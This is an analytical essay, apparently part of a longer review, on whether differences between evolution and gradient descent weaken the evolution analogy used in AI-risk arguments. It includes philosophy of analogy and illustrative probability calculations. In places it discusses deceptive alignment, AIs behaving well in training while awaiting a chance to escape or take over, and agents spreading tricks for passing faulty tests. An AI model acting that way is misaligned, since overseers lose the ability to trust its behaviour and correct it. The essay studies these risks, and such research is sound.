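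Human history gives some support to both sides. People applied old rules against killing to nuclear weapons, which no earlier generation had to think about, but they also built the weapons. Values carried over to new situations, though not always strongly enough to decide what people did.

A culture among AI agents would also change as agents spread notes and methods they found useful and easy to copy, whether or not developers would approve. A trick for getting past a faulty test could spread the same way as a good method for finding errors. Each agent might leave training with acceptable goals and still pick up bad habits from the others, much as a celibate order can recruit people with no genetic predisposition to celibacy.

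## Whether the concessions together undercut the conclusions

Writers on AI risk who concede the same difference between evolution and AI training often draw opposite lessons from it. The table marks whether each text treats a difference as reassuring, worrying or neutral. A dash means the difference plays no real part in how the text uses evolution.

| Text | Separate correction of parameters | Small genome | Humans had no concept of fitness | Developers supervise training | Speed and culture |
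|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | Neutral | Reassuring | Reassuring about proxies, worrying about deception | – | – |
| Carlsmith (two reports) | – | Neutral | Reassuring | Reassuring in part | Neutral |
| Supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* | Worrying | Worrying | – | – | Neutral |
| Soares | – | – | – | Reassuring in part | Neutral |
| Ngo and colleagues | – | – | – | – | – |

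Carlsmith's row combines his 2021 report on power-seeking with his 2023 report on scheming. "Reassuring in part" means the author accepts the point but doubts it is enough.

Two more concessions don't fit these columns. Yudkowsky and Soares think the most obvious difference is the learner's task. Human ancestors had to cooperate, compete and find mates in small groups, while AIs imitate human text and solve artificial problems. Yudkowsky and Soares expect some readers to suggest training AIs in simulated tribes, and reply that gradient descent would probably find different solutions even in an environment exactly like the ancestral one.

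Carlsmith adds that natural selection has no clear equivalent of a future chance to escape or take over. An AI might behave well in training because it expects such a chance. So even if endless selection would make people sincerely value genetic fitness, that would be only weak evidence that AIs would be sincere too. Unlike most of the other concessions, this one makes the human case less reassuring rather than less alarming.

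### Which differences matter

Counting the entries in the table would not show how much they weaken the analogy. John Stuart Mill proposed a similar count in the nineteenth century, when he argued that if two things share nine out of ten known properties, the probability that they share another is 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) objects that nobody knows how to count properties. For example, gradient descent's separate correction of each parameter could count as one difference from evolution or as a billion.

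Many similarities are also irrelevant. The relation "has the same colour as" between swans is formally much like the relation "is the same length as" between line segments, but the fact that swans of the same colour often gather in groups gives no reason to conclude that line segments of the same length do.

The philosopher Mary Hesse argued in 1966 that in a good analogy, the shared features must help to cause, in the familiar case, the feature that the argument predicts in the new one. The argument fails if the new case is known to lack something essential to that causal connection. For example, an analogy with flowing fluid helped physicists develop the theory of heat conduction, but Hesse thought it became unacceptable once they discovered that heat, unlike fluid, is not conserved.

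The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers Hesse's condition slightly too strict, because what is essential depends on the argument. It describes a later version by Paul Bartha, who starts with the connection in the familiar case and asks what that connection relies on. For example, among rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, one might guess that among boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. The third dimension of boxes undermines this analogy only if the proof about rectangles relies on something that boxes lack, which Bartha calls a critical disanalogy.

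A difference between the two things being compared can strengthen an argument from analogy. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple organisms might live on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago and so less like Antarctica, but the argument is stronger for ancient Mars because cold makes life harder. Similarly, an AI that understands its training is less like an early human, but this difference makes deception more likely.

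This test needs a claim about *why* humans don't pursue genetic fitness, because the observation alone doesn't identify a cause that AI training might share.

### How the concessions affect each use of the analogy

The concessions do not weaken an argument that uses humans only as an illustration. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a trained system's own objective has to agree with its training objective only on the training data. It compares this to telling cats from dogs by the rule that white animals are dogs, which worked on the training data. It then gives humans as a famous example of the same mismatch, since they act for pleasure, love and curiosity. If a reader rejected the human example, the cats and dogs example would still illustrate the point.

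The human case also remains a proof of possibility. Humans are themselves a product of selection, so their existence refutes the claim that selecting by a score *always* produces minds that want the score, and it does so directly, not by analogy. But the concession about supervision lets a critic make a narrower claim, that selection works when someone is watching and knows what result they want. Humans aren't a counterexample to that claim, because no one supervised evolution.

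Selective breeding resembles AI training more closely than natural evolution does. Doomimir, the pessimist in *The Standard Analogy*, points out that selecting the chickens that lay the most eggs in a coop can produce aggressive chickens that make their neighbours less productive. Selecting insects for small populations led them to eat larvae rather than breed less. These cases show that deliberate selection can produce unwelcome behaviour, but they are little evidence of what the animals want. Simplicia, the optimist, replies that such results surprise only breeders who haven't thought carefully about what they are selecting for.

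The concessions most weaken the claim that AIs will *probably* turn out like humans. The evolution argument needs much less support to show that an AI *may* drift from its training objective than to predict that it *will*. Thomas Reid made a similarly cautious argument from analogy in 1785, when he noted that other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and concluded that it was not unreasonable to think they had inhabitants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one later philosopher found this plausible because the conclusion was so modest, though Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew so little about the planets.

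When a writer uses evolution as a model of a mechanism, it is harder to judge how much the concessions weaken the conclusions, because each proposed cause is vulnerable to different concessions.

| Possible reason why humans don't pursue fitness | Relevant concession | Does the reason apply to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Different goals led to the same behaviour | Developers can create situations that separate the goals | Yes, wherever developers miss the right situation |
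| Working out what served fitness took too much effort | AIs learn about their training objective from text | Partly, since distant consequences remain hard to predict |
| Selection could not act on ideas that people learned | Gradient descent changes what a network has learned | Mostly not |
| Nobody had the concept of fitness | Language models have concepts such as honesty | Mostly not, for objectives that people can describe |
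| Conditions changed faster than selection could respond | Developers can retrain a model within weeks | Only if an AI's situation changes faster than they respond |

The first reason holds up best, and Hubinger and colleagues can support it without evolution. The third and fourth reasons mostly fail. If those two explain most of the gap between human goals and genetic fitness, the gap is weak evidence about AI. It is hard to tell from human history how much each reason contributed, because all five applied to the same species.

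A difference from evolution also can't undercut a conclusion that was never based on evolution, such as Carlsmith's claim that power helps with almost any goal. That claim doesn't depend on whether human power-seeking comes from evolution, culture, or the economic system.

### A calculation with made-up numbers

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers can show how discounting the human case changes a forecast. Let H be the claim that the goals of advanced AIs will drift away from their training objectives, E the fact that humans don't pursue genetic fitness, and s the probability that the mechanism behind E also operates in AI training.

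If H is true and the mechanism is shared, assume that E was certain to happen. In every other case, assume that E had a probability of 0.2. Assume also that whether the mechanism is shared doesn't depend on whether H is true. The probability of E is then s + 0.2(1 − s) if H is true, and 0.2 if it is false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds of H by the ratio of these two numbers:

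[s + 0.2(1 − s)] / 0.2 = 1 + 4s.

Someone who starts at 50% has odds of 1 to 1. If s is 0.8, the odds rise to 4.2 to 1, a probability of 81%. The table gives the results for other starting points.

| Probability of H before considering humans | s = 0.8 | s = 0.2 | s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 17% | 12% |
| 30% | 64% | 44% | 34% |
| 50% | 81% | 64% | 55% |
| 80% | 94% | 88% | 83% |

Reducing s moves the probability of H closer to its starting value of 50%, but never below it. If s were zero, the human case would be equally likely whether or not H was true, so the probability would not change. A concession that only makes the mechanism less likely to be shared therefore weakens the evidence but does not make it evidence for safety.

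Some concessions do more than this because they are also facts about AI. Developers' ability to correct a model during training would be a reason for optimism even if humans had never existed. Suppose this ability lowers someone's starting probability from 50% to 30% and also lowers s from 0.8 to 0.2. The final probability then drops from 81% to 44%. The human case still raises the probability, from 30% to 44%, but developers' ability to correct the model lowers it by more.

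The figure of 0.2 also matters. It rests on the assumption that humans would probably have ended up wanting genetic fitness unless a particular mechanism prevented it. Critics can reasonably reject this. If nobody could conceive of fitness, and selection couldn't act on learned ideas, humans were likely to end up with other goals whatever is true of AI. With 0.8 instead of 0.2, even a 0.8 probability of a shared mechanism raises 50% only to 55%. If Pope is right that it would have been an enormous coincidence for people to want fitness, the number is close to 1 and the human case provides almost no evidence.

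The calculation may also count the human example twice. Everyone who argues about AI already knows that people use contraceptives, and that knowledge may have shaped their starting estimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general problem that updating on a fact changes nothing if the fact is already part of someone's background knowledge. The calculation therefore only makes sense for someone who can first estimate the danger without considering human evolution. A reader whose 50% came partly from the human example should not raise that estimate again because of it.

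### Why the concessions are not independent

Applying a separate discount for each concession overstates their combined effect if the concessions overlap. Suppose that s starts at 0.8 and each independent difference halves it. If all five differences in the first table are independent, s falls to 0.025, and the human case raises 50% only to 52%. If they amount to only two independent differences, s is 0.2 and the result is 64%.

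The concessions about separate correction and the small genome overlap the most, because both follow from natural selection acting on genes and not on the finished brain. A critic who says that human goals went wrong because selection acted through genes has already accounted for both, and would count the same fact twice by discounting the conclusions for each.

Experiments can separate evolution's crude credit assignment from its reliance on a small genome. Evolution strategies use crude credit assignment but change a network's parameters directly, while Shuvaev and colleagues combined a small artificial genome with gradient descent. Similar experiments on agents with goals could show which difference matters more, but nobody has done this for the kind of goals the risk papers warn about.

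The concession about humans' ignorance overlaps with the one about the genome, since a much larger genome would have had more room for an inborn model of DNA. The concessions about supervision and speed also overlap, because supervision achieves little if corrections arrive too late.

However, differences can have a larger effect together than separately. Someone who can't read and owns no books gains little from reading lessons or a library alone, but a lot from both. Similarly, wanting genetic fitness may have required both a concept of fitness and a way for selection to attach motivation to that concept, and humans had neither. Removing one obstacle might have changed nothing, which would make each concession look unimportant by itself.

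Critics may therefore exaggerate the damage to the conclusions if they multiply five discounts together, and defenders may underestimate it if they answer the concessions one by one. It is better to estimate s once, taking all the differences into account.

### Whether the differences affect the lesson

Doomimir admits in *The Standard Analogy* that gradient descent and natural selection differ, but he adds, "I don't think the differences are relevant to the morals I draw." The differences matter much more to one of his two morals than to the other.

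His modest moral is that training a system on a reward doesn't automatically make it pursue the reward. Simplicia accepts this at once and says the opposite view sounds like a really dumb idea. The concessions don't affect this moral, since nobody in the dialogue disputes it.

Doomimir's stronger conclusion is that the first superintelligence's goals will bear no resemblance to its training objective, but his own reasoning counts against this. He grants that if someone searched for the shortest program that did a certain kind of arithmetic correctly on numbers up to a googol (10¹⁰⁰), the program would probably work on larger numbers too. He says that whether a lesson carries over from training depends on the search method, the training examples and the situations that come later. AI training differs from human evolution in all three, so by his own account he can't dismiss those differences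 as irrelevant.

Simplicia compares natural selection to a sparse reward because it favors genes that spread but gives no guidance about how, so many strange drives can satisfy it. Developers can instead specify the outputs they expect for billions of inputs, which leaves much less room for strange solutions. She also thinks that aliens watching early humans could have predicted that their descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun. If so, the result of selection was predictable even though it didn't match the selection criterion. Doomimir answers that sane aliens could also predict the strange things that language models will end up caring about. But he gives no method for making that prediction, so it is of little use to developers.

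The two also disagree about how accurate a goal has to be. Doomimir suggests that a good future might require developers to specify 100 bits of an AI's goals correctly, which would make random success less likely than one in 10³⁰. Simplicia suspects that less accuracy is needed. She asks how much it would matter if someone reconstructed a plausible approximation of a lost Shakespeare play but got some of it wrong. The conceded differences between evolution and gradient descent cannot settle this disagreement, because someone could expect small errors to be disastrous or harmless whether or not they accept the concessions.

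At the other extreme, some critics hold that an analogy without a shared mechanism shows nothing. They think people compare evolution with AI training mainly because they call both "optimisation", and that a shared label is no reason to expect shared results. They also question what else evolution has helped anyone predict about neural networks. Comparisons with the brain have inspired several successful network designs, but comparisons with evolution have inspired few.

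Defenders of the analogy can point to some parallels. A species that adapts to one habitat may do badly in another, much as a network that fits its training data too closely may do badly on new data. Bacteria that evolve resistance to an antibiotic often lose out to ordinary bacteria when the drug is absent, and networks trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs often perform worse on normal ones. But people mostly noticed these parallels after researchers had found the effects in networks, and it is much easier to fit an analogy to known results than to predict new ones.

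The critics' principle is sound, but it doesn't refute the evolution argument, because several goals can produce the same behaviour in both evolution and gradient descent. This is the kind of shared mechanism that Hesse and Bartha require. The critics would have to show that the mechanism is too weak to matter in AI training, perhaps because dense supervision or a bias towards simple solutions selects the right goal.

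A more cautious position is that the analogy only draws attention to features of AI training, which writers then have to argue for directly. Carlsmith takes roughly this view when he calls his thought experiment about continued selection "an evocative intuition pump". Someone with this view can accept every concession without difficulty, but can't use the analogy itself as evidence for the conclusions.

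To argue that Athens should not fight its neighbour Thebes, Aristotle suggests pointing out that the Thebans' war against their own neighbours, the Phocians, was an evil. The example supports the general rule that fighting neighbours is an evil. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, anyone who already accepts the rule doesn't need the example. Similarly, a writer who can show directly that training fails to distinguish between goals doesn't need the example of human evolution. A writer who says that the analogy is only a prompt can't then cite it as extra evidence when the direct argument looks weak.

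An analogy can also draw attention to the wrong features. In the nineteenth century, some physicists thought that atoms absorbed and emitted light much as tuning forks do sound, so they searched the light for patterns like musical harmonics. Quantum theory later gave a different explanation. The human example likewise encourages researchers to look for AIs that plan in pursuit of a fixed inner goal. If future systems instead fail through, say, a loose collection of bad habits that no single goal explains, researchers could miss the problem.

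### The charge of one-sided use

Critics can also accuse writers on AI risk of keeping the worrying differences and discounting the reassuring ones, and the first table gives this charge some support. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the greater storage of a trained network as a reason to expect insincere honesty, but their supplement doesn't discuss whether this storage would also help an AI learn the complicated goal its developers intend.

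The best reply is that Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to miss any narrow target, whether the training objective or human kindness. Kindness had particular causes in humans, and removing any one of them might have prevented it. On this view, most differences between evolution and gradient descent make kindness less likely, just as most random changes to a recipe don't improve the cake. This argument is consistent as long as nobody has chosen the differences to make the target easier to hit.

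Suppose that human kindness needed four independent causes, each with a 50% chance of having an equivalent in AI training. The chance that all four do is about 6%. But developers may also be able to make an AI kind by training it directly to be considerate and correcting it when it isn't. If that works half the time, the chance of a kind AI rises to about 53%. The reply is therefore a good reason not to expect kindness by accident, but it has little bearing on kindness that developers deliberately try to produce.

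The reply is therefore weakest on supervision, because developers introduce it specifically to hit the target rather than as a random change to the recipe. Yudkowsky and Soares's answer to the idea of simulated tribes doesn't address this either. Developers who want an honest AI don't need to repeat human history if they can find a more direct route. The failure of one route doesn't show whether they can, which remains an open question.

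The charge fits Hubinger and colleagues much less well. They say that greater capacity in a model may be "both a blessing and a curse", since a larger model can represent the intended goal more accurately but is also more likely to become an inner optimizer. Similarly, they say that a penalty on slow computation may discourage inner optimizers, but that it favors quick proxies in any that still arise.

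"Risks from Learned Optimization" also considers a hopeful possibility, which it calls corrigible alignment. If an AI knows its training objective, training could make its goal point to that knowledge, so that the AI would pursue whatever it understood the objective to be. The paper treats this as less likely than deception, because an AI that already understands the objective might start to behave well for strategic reasons before training changes its goal. That argument may be wrong, but the paper can't fairly be accused of neglecting the hopeful possibility.

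Optimists can be one-sided too. Simplicia first complains that evolution is an unrelated field and that she wanted evidence about AI. Later she draws reassurance from dog breeding, expecting that dogs bred for intelligence would stay roughly loyal and friendly even as they surpassed their breeders. If the differences from gradient descent make natural selection poor evidence about AI, most of them make dog breeding poor evidence as well. The breeder's intentions do support her comparison, but breeding still works through a small genome.

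According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, advocates of an analogy normally highlight the similarities and critics play up the differences. One remedy is to apply each difference to every conclusion it affects, including the unwelcome ones. Pessimists would then have to accept that a training method able to store elaborate pretence in an AI can also store elaborate good intentions. Optimists would have to accept that supervision could itself teach an AI to deceive, because human supervisors can reward an answer for looking right, whereas natural selection involved no judge who could be misled.
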